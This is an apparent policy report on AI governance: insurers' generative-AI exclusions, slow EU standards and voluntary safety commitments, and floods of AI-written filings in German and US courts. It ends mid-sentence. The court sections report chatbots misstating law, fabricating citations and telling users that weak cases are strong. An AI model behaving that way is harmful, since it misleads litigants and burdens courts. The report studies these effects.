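Most established insurers have instead moved toward excluding AI risks. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy language for the American market, drafted exclusions for generative AI after insurers asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions became available for policies from January 2026, the same month California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, so the insurers did not respond sooner than these two legislatures.

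Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest ISO exclusion for generative AI, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising from the technology. A second form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to finished products and completed work.

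Insurers adopted the exclusion forms quickly once they existed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted no filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed exclusions by April 2026.

These figures count filings with state regulators, which allow an insurer to use a form but do not show how many customers have it. The headline of Rosanes' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) goes further than that evidence. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers can choose not to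 use the forms. A lawyer quoted in Jergler's article expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead, because businesses now use AI so widely that broad exclusions would make policies hard to sell.

An AI exclusion can apply even when AI played only a small part. In an example from Trades Coverage, a contractor uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may refuse to pay. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, so they may limit this effect, and an insurer may still have to pay for the legal defence when a claim also involves ordinary negligence (ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may cover some AI losses. A business may therefore have to go to court to find out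 what its insurance covers.

### Would insurers discipline developers?

Insurers will make AI developers safer only if they have data on past losses, courts make clear who is liable, and losses are small enough for insurers to pay. These conditions mostly don't hold for frontier AI.

Without loss data, an insurer can't set a sensible price. If it can't tell whether an AI agent that handles refunds has a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-500 chance of making a $5 million mistake in a year, the expected annual loss could be anywhere between $10,000 and $100,000. The insurer also can't tell how large a discount to give for an extra safeguard. EconoFact cites the lack of reliable data as one reason insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses. The data should improve somewhat as claims accumulate, but models change so often that last year's claims may be of little use in pricing coverage for this year's product.

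Liability is unclear for many of the most serious harms. A liability insurer pays only for what its customer owes, so it has little reason to demand safeguards against harms that no court would hold the customer responsible for, such as a criminal's misuse of a downloaded model. Court rulings can change what customers owe, so insurers' demands depend partly on litigation. If the writers who sued Anthropic had lost every claim, insurers would have had no reason to ask how developers obtain books.

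The size of the losses may be the hardest problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies with refund agents like the one above. If the agents make mistakes independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year totaling $100 million, which its $140 million in annual premiums would cover. But if all the agents run on the same model, one flaw could affect every customer at once and cost $5 billion, or nearly 36 years of premiums. Insurers could cover boilers for thousands of factory owners because one explosion did not set off the others.

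The cover on sale is small compared with the claims developers face. AgentInsured, a website that follows this market, lists limits of $25 million or more per organisation from the specialist insurer Armilla and $9.25 million from Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London. The Anthropic settlement was 60 times Armilla's $25 million figure and about 160 times Testudo's limit. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (October 2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid for a fifth of the Anthropic settlement.

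Developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. OpenAI discussed setting up a "captive", an insurance company it would own, and Anthropic used its own money to help pay for the settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A developer that pays for its own losses still has a reason to avoid them, at least up to the point of bankruptcy. But no outside insurer can inspect its work or refuse to renew its policy. For now, insurers can put pressure on companies that build modest products with AI but have much less influence over the developers of the underlying models.

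### Who pays when insurers won't

Exclusions can help by warning buyers. A contractor who learns that the policy no longer covers AI estimates may check them by hand or ask the software company to accept the risk. This works only if the contractor notices the clause, and brokers may have missed it too. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. The exclusion also puts pressure on the contractor, who can do little to make a faulty model safer.

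An exclusion does not cancel the contractor's duty to compensate an injured person. But if a court awards $2 million and the contractor has $300,000 and no coverage, the victim can recover at most 15%. Many victims of steamboat explosions also faced owners who could not pay. When insurers began to exclude cyber risks from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that generative AI has no equivalent among "admitted" products, which are those approved by state regulators.

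Congress dealt with a similar shortage in 1957, when private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy that much coverage, committed up to $500 million more in public funds, and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the sum of the two. A comparable scheme for frontier AI would guarantee victims some compensation and could give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But it would need an act of Congress, so insurance for the largest losses is unlikely to arrive before legislation.

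## Are technical standards and voluntary commitments quicker than law?

AI companies have made voluntary commitments much faster than governments have made laws, but technical standards have often been as slow as legislation. In late 2026 several leading developers agreed on ten principles after about two months of talks. The first European standard written for the AI Act took 41 months to gain legal effect, slightly longer than the Act itself took to go from the Commission's proposal to law. Voluntary commitments are also the easiest to break, and they have had the most force where legislators later wrote them into law.

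### How a standard gains legal force

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to do something, such as build a boiler or keep records of an AI system's errors. Committees of experts write the drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

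Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose experts apply through their national standards bodies. After public consultation, the 34 national members normally hold a formal vote. European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but cannot vote.

At this point the standard is still voluntary. It becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect once the Commission has checked it against the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements, so the authorities have to prove that it does not. For example, the AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system. The company can design its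 own system and show a regulator that it complies, or it can follow the listed standard, in which case the regulator has to prove that the system does not comply.

A contract can also make a standard binding. If a hospital requires its software supplier to hold a certificate under an ISO standard, a supplier that loses the certificate may lose the contract or owe damages. In the Carnegie Council article, Marchant notes that judges can also hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring principles its industry has widely accepted. In effect, the principles become evidence of what reasonable care requires. Legislators sometimes give standards legal weight themselves. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially follows federal guidance on generative AI.

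### Why Europe's standards were late

That guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the agency published on 26 January 2023. NIST consulted widely but didn't need a vote among countries. It had written most of the framework before ChatGPT's launch, so it added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

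In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. European companies could have used it to show compliance with the AI Act's rule on quality management, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its aim were too different from the Act's. An ISO management standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

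JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard. The Commission requested a full set of standards in May 2023, covering ten areas that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The original deadline was April 2025 according to a Council of the EU timeline, but August 2025 according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start.

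By then the committee had finished one standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the standard on quality management in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. If the EU had kept its original timetable, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties for ten weeks without any harmonised standard to rely on. The late standards were one of the official reasons for the Digital Omnibus, which postponed those duties.

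EN 18286 also deals more with how a company should organise its work than with how well its AI must perform. It appears to have been the only one of the standards finished by early December. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and terminology were out for public consultation, and that those on bias and data quality were not expected to reach that stage until September.

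Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, describes several causes of the delay. The subject is complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, so agreement takes time. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. The Commission probably made the task harder by sending its request seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, then replacing that request in 2025. In February 2025, officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

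Some of the work of setting standards also depends on value judgments more than technical knowledge. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that private standards bodies have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. Unlike the pressure at which a boiler plate fails, the point at which a hiring tool's worse performance for women than for men becomes unfair can't be found by experiment.

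In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Members could also skip the formal vote if the public consultation went well. The committee would then leave any comments for the next version, so a standard could be published with faults that reviewers had already found. EN 18286, however, did go through a formal vote.

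The shortcut is awkward because critics already doubted that the process was open enough. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that outsiders could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. But it also said it had no official figures and could not see who employed the experts. In November 2026 the ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026) but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent.

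### What companies promised

Voluntary commitments avoid most of these steps. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch, seven companies made promises to the White House on matters such as security testing. Nine more had joined by July 2024. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own.

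Governments then tried to spread the practice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that these three frameworks inspired the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, including three Chinese companies. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which makes the commitment less strict than it sounds.

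Two more agreements followed in late 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised the French president in November to have shutdown mechanisms. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made such mechanisms a legal requirement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked effective enforcement. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies accepted the Dumfries House Principles, two months after King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

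### Whether they kept their word

Researchers had doubts about voluntary measures before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, published a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure the programme did what it promised. Governments had set up more of these programmes than any other type of organisation, so the weakness was not confined to companies regulating themselves.

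*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made these commitments on how well they kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4% and the other ten averaged 40.7%, for an overall average of about 53%. The forum's technical reports may have helped its members, but those companies are also among the largest and best-known developers, with more staff for such work and more public attention. Because the audit relied on public evidence, a low score could mean that a company had broken a promise or that it had not disclosed what it was doing.

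The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

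Even a clear commitment lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 framework, to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but a promise that depends on what competitors do is least reliable when competition is strongest. Marchant anticipated this problem in 2021, observing that guidelines work better when companies gain from following them, whereas AI guidelines may require companies to give up profits.

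### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a stronger kind of voluntary measure, because the companies that sign it already have legal duties. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, follow the Act's division between duties for all developers and extra duties for those with the most advanced models. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

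Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation. No major Chinese developer is on the list, so the companies behind the leading open-weight models have not signed. Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has 190 signatories (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*).

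Mätzler, whose firm represents some developers, says the AI Office was very cooperative before its enforcement powers began, but its first requests for information showed that it expected companies to have signed the code or found another way to meet the code's three chapters. The code is still weaker than a harmonised standard because signing it doesn't create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

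It also leaves important judgements to developers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena would require them to disclose these choices in a common public format, without telling them what to choose. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) goes further and urges the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

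### When a promise becomes a duty

| Measure | Work began | Complete or in effect | Months | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | October 2026 | December 2026 | 2 | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 | Must prove compliance another way |
| NIST framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | 25 | Usually nothing, but may lose a legal defence |
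| EN 18286 | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 | Must prove compliance another way |
| EU AI Act, for comparison | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | Fines, once each duty applies |

The slower measures generally carry heavier consequences, but China's chatbot rules were both quick and binding. Speed depends largely on how many people have to agree, and even a voluntary European standard normally goes to a vote of 34 national members.

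The clearest example of soft law becoming binding is California's SB 53, which lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer breaks its own published safety framework. The law took effect 28 months after Anthropic published the first such framework, and legislators could draw on frameworks that companies had already tried out. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

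Early promises are therefore useful as drafts for legislation and for getting some testing done in the meantime, but they are a poor substitute for law where keeping them is expensive. Turning them into law can also take a very long time. Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to it.

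The EU code is meant to serve until there are harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but JTC 21 is currently working on standards for high-risk systems. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. At the recent rate, the length of hacking task that AI models can complete would have grown nearly 150-fold by then.

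## Is AI-generated paperwork overwhelming courts and public services?

AI-generated paperwork is straining some courts and public offices, but there is little sign so far that any have stopped functioning because of it. The best-documented examples are German social courts, which hear disputes about welfare benefits and social insurance, and US federal courts. In US federal courts, people without lawyers filed nearly 80% more civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year than in an average year before ChatGPT. Other causes probably contributed in both countries. Governments can relieve the strain quickly with fees and limits on access, but these also keep out people with valid claims.

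### Why cheap writing lengthens queues

Many public services rely on the effort of making a claim or appeal to limit demand. A person who loses a housing benefit may have a right to appeal, but they have to find the relevant rule, write the appeal and send it before the deadline. Many people give up. A chatbot can write the appeal in minutes, but an official or judge still has to read all of it.

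A simple model from queueing theory shows how a small rise in demand can cause a long delay. Suppose an office can handle an average of 100 requests a day and requests arrive at random. The average time a request spends there, in days, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Requests arriving per day | Average time in the office |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 105 | No limit, because the backlog grows by 5 requests a day |

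A 10% rise in requests, from 90 to 99 a day, makes the average time ten times as long. The effect is similar if 90 requests still arrive each day but each takes 10% longer to read. Capacity then falls to about 91 requests a day, and the average time rises to 1.1 days.

Court cases take months for other reasons, such as waiting for medical reports, so the model can't predict how long they will last. But it explains why a surge can affect a court for years. The social courts of Hesse, a German state, had a surge in 2018, well before ChatGPT. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) shows that new cases rose by almost a quarter that year, to 27,879, largely because disputes about health insurance more than doubled. The courts completed only 22,518 cases, and the backlog grew from 29,706 to 35,071. The backlog did not fall below its old level until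 2022, although fewer new cases had arrived every year since 2018.

### Agentic flooding

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. They used a language model to search for candidate cases in 12 countries, then checked the results themselves. They included a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

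Of the 2,288 services the researchers considered, 84 in 11 countries met all three criteria. Officials blamed AI in 69% of these cases. In 87%, the main cause was that people could easily use chatbots to write legally sophisticated text, which they then submitted by hand. The researchers found no evidence yet that more capable agents were filling in forms on government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

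Australia's freedom of information system gives people a right to request government documents. Officials have to process each request, so one that takes a minute to write can create hours of work. The government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back application fees, and opposition politicians called its plans undemocratic. Official accounts of being overwhelmed may be unreliable, because a government that would rather disclose less has a reason to describe requests as a nuisance.

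Schmitz and colleagues call the effects of AI-generated paperwork so far moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for larger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but they think widespread operational collapse is unlikely. The most serious cases involved courts and tax objections, where a successful claim is worth money and difficult paperwork used to limit demand.

The 84 cases can't show how common flooding is, because the search was only for services that had experienced it. They also can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 include yearly figures, and in some of these, demand began to rise before ChatGPT's launch. The search probably also missed many cases, because officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but are much less likely to notice that AI helped someone complete a short online form.

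### German social courts

New cases in Hesse's social courts rose by 19% in 2025, to 20,330. In the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier. If cases kept arriving at the first-quarter pace, the courts would receive about 24,600 in a year, which is still fewer than in 2018. But if the courts completed only as many cases as in 2025, their backlog would grow by about 4,700, or 18%, over that year. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a larger state, suits rose by 9% in 2025 but remained about a quarter below their 2018 peak, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

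Applications for urgent rulings have increased much faster. A claimant who can't wait more than a year for a judgment, perhaps because the rent is due, can ask the court for a provisional decision. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that these applications rose by 53% in 2025, mostly in the second half of the year, and that much of the evidence points to AI. Claimants without lawyers use chatbots to overcome language barriers or because they can't find a specialist. Germany has about 1,600 certified specialists in social law and about 11,300 in employment law, according to a Bundestag document.

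Judges complain as much about the content of AI-generated submissions as about their number. In Hesse, they have to check long submissions that often misstate the facts or cite the law incorrectly. When a court asks a question, some claimants reply with another long AI-generated text and trust the chatbot's legal opinion over the court's. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages. Rath (2026) reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* that by August 2026 the president of the Federal Social Court was warning that urgent applications could block the system.

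AI isn't the only plausible cause. The Hessian courts also cite a weak economy and rising living costs. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from welfare campaigners and lawyers who blame harsher decisions by job centres, the offices that pay basic income support. Urgent court applications against job centres between January and July 2026 were up 125% on the same months of 2025, while ordinary suits were up 19%.

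The Duisburg figures are some evidence that harsher decisions are not the whole explanation. Urgent applications about basic income support rose by 45% there in 2025, while ordinary suits on the same subject rose by 1%. Harsher decisions should have increased both, unless they mainly affected people in immediate need. Chatbots may be encouraging people to ask for urgent rulings they would not previously have known about. This is only an inference, since the court does not report how many applicants used AI.

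The Duisburg court completed 8% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and its backlog grew by 4%. Its average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, but this average includes only completed cases, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the court was coping.

### People without lawyers in US federal courts

The American evidence is better because researchers can examine millions of court records. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% involved pro se litigants, who go to court without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed roughly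 level.

Almost all the growth in pro se filings, those made by people without a lawyer, came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a clear complaint is a large part of the work. Areas that require sustained expertise, such as patents, changed little. In all but six states, pro se filings in 2025 exceeded their highest annual total before ChatGPT.

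The cases also took more work. A docket records each motion, response and order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers also use AI.

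Courts still resolved the same share of pro se cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Shah and Levy don't know how judges managed this. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Judges may have had spare capacity, or they may be giving each document less attention, which the records would not show.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards, and was 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The study also scored 12,842 complaints filed without a lawyer, most of them about civil rights or federal statutes, on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose combined score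 passed a threshold. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also passed it, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the percentage that did from the percentage of later complaints flagged. This left 13.9% of later complaints as probably AI-written, excluding those on standard court forms.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 37% more legal citations per thousand words than other complaints from the same period, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not win more often. These figures cover only finished cases, so they may change as slower cases end.

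Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that the results of pro se cases had barely changed overall. The two findings are compatible, because if about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is easy to miss.

### Is AI the cause?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignore other reasons people go to court without lawyers. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their debts can't afford lawyers either. The Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, so more people may have had to sue for themselves. An official at the National Center for State Courts likewise said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*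 that nobody had shown that AI was causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have happened.

Debt is the weaker explanation because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the number of pro se defendants fell slightly. The retreat from enforcement fits the evidence better because it would produce more plaintiffs, especially in civil rights cases. It could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the earlier rise to 31,478 cases in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before Trump returned to office.

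Georgetown Law also doubts the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-generated text. Such tools can wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers, and nobody had tested this one on legal documents. But when Shah and Levy ran it on 800 complaints filed between 2019 and 2022, it flagged only one, so false alarms are unlikely to account for the 18% it flagged in early 2026. That sample included complaints by lawyers, so it can't show how many pro se litigants used AI.

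Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so they had no unaffected courts to use for comparison. The timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints together make it likely that AI contributed a good deal, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Access to justice

Georgetown Law objects more fundamentally to treating these litigants as a burden. People have a right to go to court, and many use AI because they can't find or afford a lawyer. One of them, Nan Zhong, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He later partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed.

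More people may be getting something from the courts, even if a typical case is no stronger than before. Pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. Some of these settlements may be worth little, but many of the people who settled might have received nothing if they had been unable to write a complaint.

Cohen-Sasson is more cautious and distinguishes getting help with drafting from getting a remedy. A chatbot can produce fluent legal prose, but it is less reliable at turning a person's circumstances into a plausible legal claim. It may also tell users that a weak case is strong, when a lawyer would advise them to drop it. The benefits don't seem to go mainly to the poorest litigants. The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

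Delays could also deny justice to people who never used AI. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said that courts may become easier to access while waits get longer. Federal courts have not slowed down so far, but a ruling on an urgent benefit claim helps much less if it comes after the claimant has been evicted.

### What could reduce the strain?

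| Remedy | How soon it could work | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Quickly, if a payment system exists | Number of requests | Deters people with little money |
| Rate limits | Quickly | Repeated requests | Blocks people with several valid claims |
| Identity checks | Quickly only where digital identity systems exist | Fake and repeated requests | Excludes people without accepted identification |
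| Redesigned services | Often years | Number and length of requests | Needs money and often new laws |
| AI triage | Soon for narrow tasks | Reading time | May overlook a valid claim |

German officials are leaning towards fees. Claimants currently pay nothing to use the social courts. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Saxony's justice minister was considering a charge after receiving reports of complaints up to 300 pages long. The newspaper taz reported days later that the justice ministers of the German states wanted action against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee".

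The Hessian courts make a reasonable case for charging fees. They argue that claimants who risk nothing pursue even hopeless cases, and that other German courts charge fees and offer legal aid to people who can't pay. They also argue that a system with fees would pay lawyers more, so more lawyers would take these cases and could talk clients out of weak ones.

Whether a fee deters someone depends on how much money they have as well as how strong their case is. Suppose a court can handle 100 applications a day and receives 120, of which 40 are valid. A fee that deters a quarter of all applicants cuts arrivals to 90, and the average time in the queue model falls to 0.1 days. But if it deters valid and invalid claims equally, ten people a day with valid claims give up. The court's statistics would show the shorter wait but not the lost claims, because they don't include people who never applied.

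The assumption that a third of claims are valid is plausible. Sell reports that about one in three completed suits against job centres in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. Judges reject most of the claims they decide, but many offices concede or settle before a ruling. In Saxony, authorities conceded 1,403 suits in 2025 and settled another 576, according to Medienservice Sachsen.

A refund for successful claimants would make a fee fairer, but someone who can't buy food this week may not have the money to pay it first. A waiver for poor claimants helps too, but applying for it means another form for them to complete and the court to read. Fees may also not work well. US federal courts already charge $405 to file a civil case, yet the surge still happened, and the number of paying litigants grew faster than the number with waivers.

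Rate limits exclude fewer people if a small group of repeat filers is causing the problem. But 79% of the flagged complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. Neither a limit of, say, three cases a year nor an identity check would affect most of these people, or stop a genuine claimant from filing a 300-page complaint. Both measures are better suited to organised campaigns that submit thousands of requests under many names.

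Some American judges have tried to restrict the use of AI in court filings. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 100 judicial orders, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Fabricated citations are a real problem for judges. By April 2026 one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents, 803 of them involving people representing themselves. But a ban is hard to enforce, and it would hurt litigants who depend on AI because English is not their first language. Requiring filers to check every citation would address the problem more directly.

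Redesigning how people file claims can reduce work without turning anyone away. A short online form could ask claimants what the office decided, why they think it was wrong and when their rent is due, so the judge would not have to search a long submission for those facts. The German judges' association NRV (2026) has proposed assisted digital access to the social courts, and the Frankfurt social court is testing a video service in which staff write down a person's application. These services need staff or new software, and larger reforms can take years. In the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, governments had made only small changes of this kind.

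AI triage is faster to introduce. The Hessian courts want software to summarise long submissions and check citations, leaving the decisions to judges. Governments had adopted AI tools in a quarter of the 84 cases, usually for a single step. A summary could leave out the one valid point in a long and confused complaint, and an unrepresented claimant may not know how to object. A tool that sorts cases by urgency is safer if a person still reads every case before rejecting it.

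Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to choose fees and other obstacles because these are often the only measures ready when a surge arrives. They recommend identifying vulnerable services, planning identity checks and settling legal questions in advance. Governments could also prevent some disputes by making better decisions. People filed about half a million objections to German job centres' decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least partly, and in about half of those, the office had made a mistake or failed to do something it should have done. At those rates, more careful decisions could prevent roughly 60,000 to 85,000 objections a year without deterring anyone from making a valid claim.

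## What happens to public consultation and expert review when text is cheap to produce?

When a benefits office receives too many appeals, people wait longer. Public consultation and expert review can fail in a different way, because they produce judgements. A consultation should tell officials how a proposed rule would affect people and how much they care about it. Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers, should show which work is sound. Officials and editors have long treated the effort behind a text as part of the evidence. If a chatbot writes the text, they may process every submission on time and still reach worse decisions.

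### Effort as a signal

If a state legislator receives 500 individually written letters against a bill, and each took an hour to write, staff can infer that about 500 people object and that each cared enough to spend an hour saying so. Printed form letters have long required less effort, but staff could recognise them by their identical wording. A chatbot can write 500 different letters in minutes. Staff can learn little from those letters about how strongly the senders feel, and nothing about how many senders there are if one person invented all the names.

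Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that the effort of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. AI has weakened that filter without making papers comparably easier to check.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, sets out when checking is worthwhile:

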